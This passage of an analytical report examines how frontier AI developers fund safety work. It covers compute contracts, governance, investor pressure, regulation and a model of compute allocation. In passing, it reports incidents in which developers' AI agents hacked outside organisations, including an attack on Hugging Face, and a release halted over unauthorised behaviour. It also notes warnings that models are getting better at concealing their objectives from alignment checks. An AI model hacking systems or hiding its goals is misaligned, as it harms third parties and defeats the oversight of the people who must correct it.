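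The public evidence supports competition as one cause of OpenAI's reduced testing in 2025, but it can't show how much of the reduction competition explains. The newspaper's sources described competitive pressure, but they also said OpenAI had reduced the resources for testing, which is consistent with cost-cutting too. Repeating the earlier, longer tests on o3 could have checked the company's claim about efficiency.

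Competition is a weaker explanation for the missing monitors in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI already had a monitoring system, and switching it on need not have delayed a release. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 also shows that a developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals, though OpenAI paused only after the attack had made continuing as before much less attractive.

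## How the source of funding changes the decision

A developer also has to satisfy whoever pays for its chips. Investors, suppliers, foundations and governments want different things for their money, and some have much more power to get them. A supplier with a binding contract can affect a safety budget more than a shareholder who cares about safety but has almost no say in running the company.

### Venture and strategic investors

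Venture investors buy shares in a private company and expect to sell them later for much more. They can vote, take board seats or refuse to join the next funding round, and that refusal is a serious threat to a company that loses money. They have little reason to argue over a safety team's budget, which is small next to the cost of chips, but more reason to object if a safety decision threatens the value of the whole company.

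OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed how strong that pressure can be. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders when they fired Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. The board had not fired Altman over a safety budget, so the episode is weak evidence of how investors view safety spending. But it does suggest that a board with full legal control can still lose when investors and staff unite against it. A board that tried to stop a profitable release might face the same opposition.

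Anthropic is less exposed to this threat for now. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its safety compute, roughly estimated earlier at $356 million for half a year, is about 0.3% of that cash. Any shortage its safety researchers face is more likely to be of chips or colleagues than of money.

Strategic investors invest partly to win business. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both also sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Anthropic has created a class of shares without general voting rights, mainly for such partners, so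 their influence comes from supplying the company.

A chip supplier earns the same from a chip whether it runs a safety evaluation or a training experiment, so the supplier has no direct reason to oppose safety work. It does have a reason to oppose a slowdown that would shrink its next order, though long contracts protect its revenue until then. The venture investor Veni Dhir says in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) that infrastructure providers "capture the most certain returns".

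### Anthropic's compute commitments

Published totals for what Anthropic has agreed to spend on compute range from $518 billion to $901 billion, depending mostly on the date of the filing and which contracts are included.

The lowest figure, $518.2 billion, comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* breaks it down into $161.2 billion for equipment leases involving Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's total from the draft, which is over $600 billion. The $86 billion it lists for renting Nvidia chips from smaller suppliers such as Nscale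 and Lambda is almost exactly the difference between the two totals.

Several contracts had grown by the time Anthropic filed publicly in October. The SpaceX deal, which covers the xAI capacity, had risen to $120.5 billion, and the Microsoft deal to $44.9 billion. Tom's Hardware's total for the named deals included $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips due between 2028 and 2031. Fortune's narrower count, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) cites, combined those chips with $417 billion of other agreements.

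Anthropic published its own total in November. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts it at $895.4 billion, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports it had reached $900.9 billion eight days later.

| Total | Reported or calculated by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, via CNA | Six partners in the September draft |
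| Over $600 billion | Wall Street Journal, via Asianet Newsable | The same, plus smaller suppliers of Nvidia chips |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, via UA.News | $417 billion of agreements, plus future Google chips |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All deals named in the October filing, plus future Google chips |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's filing of 10 November | Purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute |

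Anthropic's own total of $895 billion is the best one to use, but it covers a different set of deals from the Tom's Hardware sum. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that it leaves out the future Google chips and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed dollar commitment. The named contracts with fixed or maximum amounts come to about $640 billion, so at least $250 billion must come from other deals. Some of these are probably long data-centre leases, since the payments run to 2045.

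About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined $413.7 billion share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. In the October filing, the contracts with those four and Nscale total about $475 billion, and Anthropic can leave them only in narrow cases, such as a supplier's breach or failure to deliver. Part of the $41.3 billion Lambda deal is equally firm. The large exception is the SpaceX contract, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

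These sums fall due over many years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and about half of the total is due before the end of 2030.

### What fixed payments do to a pause

Suppose a developer stops its research for two weeks and loses progress worth $1.5 billion. If it can return its rented chips and save $1 billion in rent, the pause costs $500 million. If a fixed contract requires it to pay for the chips anyway, the pause costs the full $1.5 billion, three times as much.

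Anthropic's payments for the coming year average almost $1.4 billion a week. If two thirds of this went to research, training and internal use, as in the first half of 2026, leaving the chips used for that work idle for two weeks would waste about $1.8 billion. That is roughly 14 times the earlier estimate of the revenue Anthropic would lose by delaying a new model for two weeks.

A pause in training doesn't have to leave chips idle. Anthropic has more customer demand than it can serve, so it could rent out much of the capacity through Claude and keep most of the revenue. It could also give the chips to its safety teams at no extra compute cost. OpenAI moved computing power towards safety around the time it paused training. While demand exceeds supply, a developer with fixed contracts can pause training fairly cheaply.

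A delay that slows revenue growth is more dangerous. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes the resulting risk, which comes from the prospectus: if growth is slower than the company expects, it could strain Anthropic's cash and raise the risk of default. A developer in that position would find it harder to hold back its best-selling model, even if it could afford every safeguard the model needed.

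Slow revenue growth could make one of Anthropic's financing deals more expensive. Anthropic can pay some of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, loans that the holder can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, gives the interest rate as 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year. Missing the conditions would also let the holder convert notes at 85% of the market price, receiving $100 of shares for every $85 of debt. A two-week release delay seems unlikely to trigger these terms, but six months without a new model might.

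Anthropic has enough money to get through a short pause. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more. Together, these would cover the coming year's payments for existing orders more than three times. But those payments average about $105 billion a year until the end of 2030, while third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. The company needs to keep growing to make the payments, so the pressure to release models on time is likely to be worse in 2029 than in 2027.

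Contracts that a developer can end on short notice, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, make a long pause less expensive. At full delivery Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, but after the initial periods it could stop within 90 days. Short-term capacity usually costs more, though a developer that expected to need a long pause might reasonably regard the extra price as insurance.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

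A company that sells shares to the public has to describe what could go wrong. Anthropic's S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

In the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic presents safety partly as an expense with an uncertain return. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety. It also told investors that revenue depends on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

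Anthropic also warned that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate protections in place, and that AI that helps with research could push progress beyond its ability to evaluate new models. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company expects its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, sees Anthropic as asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

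Insurance affects how much of the harm a developer bears. An insurer that covered catastrophes would charge careless developers more, giving them a reason to build safeguards early. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover the largest accidents. If so, premiums would give developers no incentive to prevent the accidents that matter most.

Lawyers write risk factors like these largely to protect a company from later claims that it misled shareholders, and a warning that safeguards may fail does not commit the company to improving them. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus covers only what AI could cost shareholders. He wants Anthropic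 to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else.

The warnings may still make safety spending easier to defend. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic told investors its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. A shareholder who bought after reading that has weaker grounds to complain about a late release.

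### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. That leaves 49.9% for public investors, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out, so they could lose every vote even if they all agreed.

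Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic wants them to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust itself can't dismiss the chief executive, but a board majority normally can. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

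This makes it very hard for outside shareholders to force Anthropic to cut its safety budget, and also hard for them to force an increase. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's sets a minimum safety budget, so the amount depends on what a few people think is right. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees more as a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

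Formal control may also be weaker than it looks. Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff hold a great deal of equity, as OpenAI's did, and could pressure the board by threatening to leave, whatever voting rights their shares carry.

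### What the stock market can do

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed the first day at about $97. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including employees' options and similar rights.

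Public investors who can't outvote the founders can still sell. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce Anthropic's market value by $13 billion, about 18 times the estimated annual cost of its safety compute. Investors worried about returns would therefore gain little by pushing to cut the safety budget, and would care far more about a late model or a weak quarter. The share price also affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise more money and what it can pay its staff, who hold many of its 1.77 billion outstanding options.

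On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure and would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models. His message is quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the new money strengthened the company's resolve, and he has a point, because a company with over $200 billion can afford to wait. But he named no test that a model has to pass and no outsider who can check. His pledge is also in tension with the prospectus, which describes frequent releases as essential to the business. The pledge will mean more if Anthropic holds back an important model in a quarter when investors are counting on it.

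The Standard reported that Anthropic was considering a change to its safety policy that would require people to review decisions in some of its research and development. This would slow work that Claude increasingly does alone. A company that cared only about its share price would probably not have raised the idea during a share offering.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI still relies on private investors, though The Paypers expects it to go public as early as 2027. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business by appointing and removing its directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to delay a release.

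The foundation differs from Anthropic's trust because it owns a large part of the company it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, although later funding rounds have probably diluted the foundation's stake. If a long pause cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $16 billion that it could have given away. Its directors could sincerely believe that OpenAI does more good by moving faster, because that pays for more medical research. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, since their share carries no right to profits.

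The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which means technical work on reducing risks from AI. It did not announce how it would divide the money or a deadline for spending it. Even a tenth of the total would far exceed the budgets of most public AI safety programmes. However, grants to outside researchers don't pay for monitoring inside OpenAI. The company could point to the foundation's generosity while deferring its own safeguards.

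### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory only have to persuade their parent companies to fund their next models. Alphabet, Google's parent, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion, mostly from advertising. Either company could stop training models for a month and still pay its bills. In principle, this gives the two laboratories more freedom to be careful than OpenAI or Anthropic has.

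Funding from a parent company makes safety spending less visible and easier to cut. A laboratory inside a large company gets its budget from executives who also have to fund advertising, phones and cloud services, and outside investors see only the combined results. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and around half at Alphabet, which protects executives whether or not they are careful.

Weakening investors' influence doesn't always favour safety, since investors sometimes notice a danger before executives do. For years Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Although the case involved social media rather than frontier models, founder control helped the company ignore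 shareholders who were asking for more safety.

### Public and philanthropic budgets

Governments and charities don't expect a financial return. They pay for tests and research that everyone can use, but their budgets are small compared with those of frontier developers. The last row of the table repeats the rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute for comparison.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
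|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million ($88 million) | 2025–26 budget |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | up to $10 million | fiscal year 2026 |
| Alignment Project, a grant fund led by the UK institute | about £27 million ($36 million) | total announced by early 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy | about $40 million | one call for research proposals in 2025 |
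| Anthropic's safety compute, estimated | about $356 million | first half of 2026 |

The UK institute's annual budget would have covered about six weeks of Anthropic's safety compute, and the American centre's about five days. These comparisons slightly overstate the gap in Anthropic's favour, because public testers often get free access to models without paying for the chips that run them. A government can't quickly expand its testing by spending more if developers refuse to give it access.

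Grants have a similar problem with scale. At $2 an hour, $40 million would rent about 2,300 advanced chips for a year and leave nothing for salaries. That is enough compute for many useful experiments on small models, but not for research that requires training a frontier model. Grant-makers can pay for ideas that no company would profit from, as long as the ideas don't need much compute.

Public and philanthropic funders are more independent than developers, though less so than they seem. OpenAI contributed about $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would be worth about $120 billion at the offering price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety, it would be 30 times the size of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. The money would depend on Anthropic's share price, and researchers hoping to receive it might hesitate to criticise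 the company.

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to a public benefit fund. The shares would be worth about $55 billion at the offering price, but a fund with a broad charitable purpose may spend little of that on AI safety.

### A state programme with a security budget

The US nuclear weapons complex has a public budget line for security, which no AI developer has. For fiscal year 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration asked Congress for about $18.8 billion for weapons activities. Of this, roughly $1 billion was for physical security, including guards, barriers and background checks, and nearly $600 million was for information technology and cybersecurity. Physical security was about 5% of the weapons request, and the two together were about 8% to 9%.

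The 5% and Anthropic's 6% cover different work. Anthropic's figure was for safety research and testing, while the nuclear one covers protection against theft and attack and leaves out most of the work on making the weapons themselves safe. Anthropic's expectation that 5% to 10% of its employees would work on security is a closer match, though it counts people instead of dollars.

The separate budget line matters more than the percentage. Congress can see if the agency asks for less money for guards, and officials can't freely move large sums from guards to warheads during the year. OpenAI's Superalignment team, with its quarterly compute budgets, had no comparable protection. A frontier developer could copy this arrangement by setting aside chips for safety once a year and requiring the board to approve any cut.

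Other parts of the comparison fail. The weapons complex has one customer and no revenue to lose when a project is late, so its managers don't have to choose between a new fence and a product that could bring in billions of dollars. Nuclear material is hard to move and impossible to copy, while model weights are files that can be copied and that the company has to use constantly. A government that pays for both the weapons and the guards bears much of the harm from a theft, so it has less reason to underspend than a company with limited liability.

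Security can fail even when it has dedicated funding. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Broken cameras and a slow response contributed more to the breach than a lack of funding did. A budget floor would ensure that a developer spends money on security, but someone would still have to test whether that security works.

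### Whether private money helps or harms safety

The argument against private funding is that investors profit from capability and bear only part of the harm from an accident. Fixed contracts make slowing down expensive, and staff with valuable shares have a reason to side with investors. On this view, a company will act on its good intentions only until doing so costs too much. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI and the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute support this view, although neither proves that investors demanded less safety spending.

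The opposite argument is that only profitable developers can pay for safeguards at the necessary scale. If Anthropic monitored 30% of the computing it has to pay for in the coming year, at OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, the monitoring would cost about $4.2 billion, nearly 50 times the UK institute's annual budget. Even with enough money, a public body could not easily take over this work, because monitoring has to run inside the developer's own systems. Investors may even welcome the spending if it prevents an accident that would destroy the value of their shares.

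Both arguments can be right about different safeguards. Private money works well for monitoring that protects customers, filters that keep a product legal, and tests that catch embarrassing failures. A developer that pays its own examiner can choose a lenient one, so private money is a poor source of funding for independent testing, where even small amounts of public money are useful.

Neither customer revenue nor public funding is well suited to paying for the highest level of protection for model weights. Nevo estimates that this protection would cost tens of billions of dollars. Customers have little reason to pay for it, and the UK institute's budget would have to grow several hundredfold to cover it. A state that treated frontier models the way it treats nuclear material could afford it, but would probably also want a say in who uses the models.

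## What has made developers spend more

Most of the known increases in safety spending came after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Laws have so far done more to make developers disclose how they manage risk than to make them pay for safeguards. Several researchers have therefore proposed a minimum safety budget.

### OpenAI's pauses

Constantin explains that OpenAI's training pause in August followed both the Hugging Face attack and the worrying Astra test results of 7 August. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI announced the pause eleven days after the Astra results and four weeks after it learned what its agents had done, which suggests that the results at least affected the timing. OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its new safeguards, so it lost less than two weeks of research.

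On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Sam Altman had already put off the company's share offering until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to his interview with Fortune, relayed in KIOS's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Delaying the offering doesn't pay for any safeguard, and it leaves OpenAI without the kind of cash that Anthropic raised in November.

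Other developers had similar incidents in 2026. KTVU lists three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models, one company hacked by Meta's Muse, and three hacked by Google's Gemini. Anthropic found its models' breaches by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In August, less than three weeks after disclosing them, it said it did not need to slow down. Gemini's breaches happened in May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

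An incident can increase safety spending in two ways. Managers may learn that an accident is more likely than they thought, and if the public finds out, customers and politicians may make the company bear more of the harm. A secret incident has only the first effect. The second was strong at OpenAI and Anthropic by September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Lawmakers from both US parties responded to his posts. Coxon thought warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American developers to agree to slow down.

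### Anthropic's November commitments

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced voluntary measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

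Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. If AI makes this kind of work cheaper, a company could become more secure without increasing its security budget to match.

Amodei said that the delay was not a response to any incident. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had given another reason for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports his claim. If capabilities arrive twice as fast, a safeguard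 the company expected to need in 24 months has to be ready in 12.

The delay also goes further than Anthropic's S-1, which, according to Mowshowitz, said the company would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has now delayed a model on its own, although Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's troubles may have made this easier, since it had just halted a release and was less of a threat.

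Anthropic could lose about $390 million in revenue if the six weeks delay the model's release by the same amount and the model would have raised revenue by the 5% assumed earlier. Anthropic can recover some of that by using the spare chips to serve customers. Investors don't seem to have minded. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

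The 100 additional staff make up about 2% of Anthropic's workforce. At an assumed $1 million each, they cost $100 million a year, or about 0.14% of the company's roughly $70 billion in annual costs. The move looks much larger relative to Anthropic's safety staff. Glass.ai found only 119 people working on safety there in March, and even if that count missed two thirds of them, 100 more would be an increase of 28%. Postponing pre-training also makes it easier to lend out the people who do it, but their old teams will probably want them back when it starts.

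A developer has a commercial reason to pay for a safety programme if it helps to attract scarce researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz approves of this method, though he suspects that some recruits name a safety practice mainly to seem like a good fit. He also calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate", and argues that by racing to build advanced AI while setting an example, the company encourages others to race too.

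### Lasting and temporary changes

Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's changes also include decisions that it can easily reverse, along with new systems.

| Change | Is it likely to last? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | No. The largest run restarted on 28 August |
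| OpenAI's halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Applies to one model |
| OpenAI's isolated environments and Control Room | Yes, because its research jobs now depend on them |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Probably, but OpenAI could reduce it to save compute |
| OpenAI's shift of 5–10% of its compute | Unclear |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | No, though Anthropic will extend it if safety progress falls short by January |
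| Anthropic's transfer of staff | Unclear, because managers can move people back |
| Anthropic's restricted clusters | Yes, and it plans to move more research into similar ones |

Developers are most likely to keep the changes they have already paid for, since dismantling a secure cluster, for example, would save little. Safety staff and compute are easier to reassign because capability teams can use them immediately.

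### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to spend on safety. Its safety and security chapter requires a signatory's management to ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. But the code sets no amount, so a developer could comply with a safety share of 3% or 30%. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

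California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. That is much less than the $60 million that a developer gained by postponing a $200 million safeguard in the earlier example. The fine could also encourage developers to put fewer commitments in their frameworks, so that there are fewer they can be fined for breaking. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI left its cyber tests unmonitored in July. One case doesn't show that the law has no effect, but it does show that publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a developer will pay for every safeguard it needs.

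Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement, so developers have to pay for audits but not for any particular level of protection. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI treats SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as having a common core, and asks Congress to build a national law on it.

In September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, and to having internal teams check the controls, independent auditors assess them and a board committee oversee the results. The accord doesn't specify how much compute the companies should devote to safety research.

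| Rule | Does it require safety spending? | Does it require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, but with no minimum | Yes, mostly to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, to the public and the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Only for audits | Yes |
| White House accord | No, though signatories agree to pay for controls and auditors | To auditors, but voluntarily |

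Amodei's proposals for new legislation would probably affect budgets more. He wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under such a rule, an unfinished safeguard would delay a product. If each day's delay cost a developer $9 million in revenue, the developer could justify spending up to $9 million to finish the safeguard a day earlier. The effect on spending would depend on where the thresholds were set, which Amodei's essay does not specify.

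He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, so safety teams would have the best AI assistance to themselves during that time and would get more done without a larger share of the chips.

Regulators would need the staff to enforce rules like these. The think tank IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026.

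### Proposals for minimum shares

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion, more than five times the estimated $356 million that went to safety. The gap might be smaller, because "ethical use" covers work that Anthropic did not include in its 6% figure for safety.

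*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that developers use at least 70% of their total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. It would be a large change for Anthropic, which used at most 27% of its compute spending to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026.

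The 25% floor is close to the one-third proposal in *Science*. About two thirds of Anthropic's compute went to R&D, so a third of that is about 22% of the total. The proposals differ much more in how much capability research they allow. A company that followed the *Science* proposal could still use two thirds of its R&D compute to improve its models, but only a sixth under the two floors.

AI Futures Project would start by requiring companies to devote at least about 5% of their total compute to safety, a share low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research. Anthropic devoted 6% of its R&D compute to safety, or about 4% of its total compute, so a 5% floor would have required about a quarter more safety compute. The company would also have had to publish the safety work.

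### How Gan's model works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when the compute for a minimum level of safety research comes from customers and when it comes from capability research.

In the model, a single developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the share for capability research slows progress to about 71% of its former speed and delays the end by 4.1 months.

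Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger:

monthly danger = (danger from having the model + danger from each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge)

Slower progress leaves more time to learn before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to each model. The chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is the sum of the risk in each month.

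Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute. The rest grows with the square root of safety's share:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Customers also get diminishing returns from compute, so cutting their share from 45% to i costs them this fraction of the services they would have received during the 18 months:

loss to customers = 1 − √(i ÷ 45%)

Gan's main case allows a loss of 11.5%, or about two months of services. That is enough to cut customers' share to 35.2% and raise safety's to 14.8%, while capability research keeps its 50%. Safety then learns 36% faster. The results depend on when the developer uses the extra compute:

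| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of capability progress, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, reduced in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

Safety research works better when done early because it protects against all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less from early research, because models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

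The fall from 75% to 51% depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%, which is his reading of another judgement in the same example. If the starting chance is 25%, the best of these rules reduces it to about 14%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues, a constant rule with the same limit on customers' losses still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

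### Who should give up the compute

In the model, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the final AI model by about three days. Because the delay gives more time for learning, this reduces danger by 25% more than taking the same point from customers. But customers also wait longer for better AI models and for the compute that capability research frees up when it finishes.

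Which source is cheaper therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95% at the end, so delay would cost them a lot and taking the compute from them now would be cheaper. If they could use none of it, taking compute from capability research would be cheaper. The two sources cost the same when customers' final share is 63.5%.

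The larger the safety programme, the stronger the case for taking its compute from capability research, because each further cut to customers' services hurts them more. If customers could lose more than about 30% of their services, capability research would be the better source even when they could use all the compute it freed. It would also be the better source at a developer that started with more than 64% of its compute in capability research, because losing one percentage point would then slow that research less.

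Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research, but notes that the 73% includes free users and internal work. Subtracting the most Anthropic could have spent on free access leaves about 66%, just above the 64% cut-off. For OpenAI, he cites Epoch AI's estimates that R&D took about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the cheaper source of extra safety compute may have changed within a year.

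The answer also depends on how quickly the benefit to customers diminishes as they get more compute. Gan assumed a square root rather than estimating the rate from data. If returns diminish faster (a fourth root), taking safety compute from capability research always gives up less benefit than taking it from customers. If they diminish more slowly (a power of three quarters), taking it from customers gives up less, even if customers can use none of the freed compute. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which measurements would settle the question than for answering it. In practice, OpenAI says it took its extra safety compute from training, and Anthropic has delayed a training run.

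### Relabelling

A company that uses 6% of its R&D compute for safety could meet a one-third minimum by relabeling some of its other projects, such as training models to follow instructions, as safety work.

AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from all work that counts toward the floor. Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million and gives a company a $30 million advantage if the result stays secret. If publication let rivals copy the result and cut that advantage to $5 million, the company would have no reason to run the experiment on its safety compute. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

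Publication can also make safety research less useful, because companies may keep their newest models and code out of it to avoid revealing secrets. AI Futures Project would exempt details such as a model's architecture from publication, and researchers could ask auditors for more exemptions. Alternatively, it suggests, companies could keep the research private while auditors estimate how much the findings would help the companies' models.

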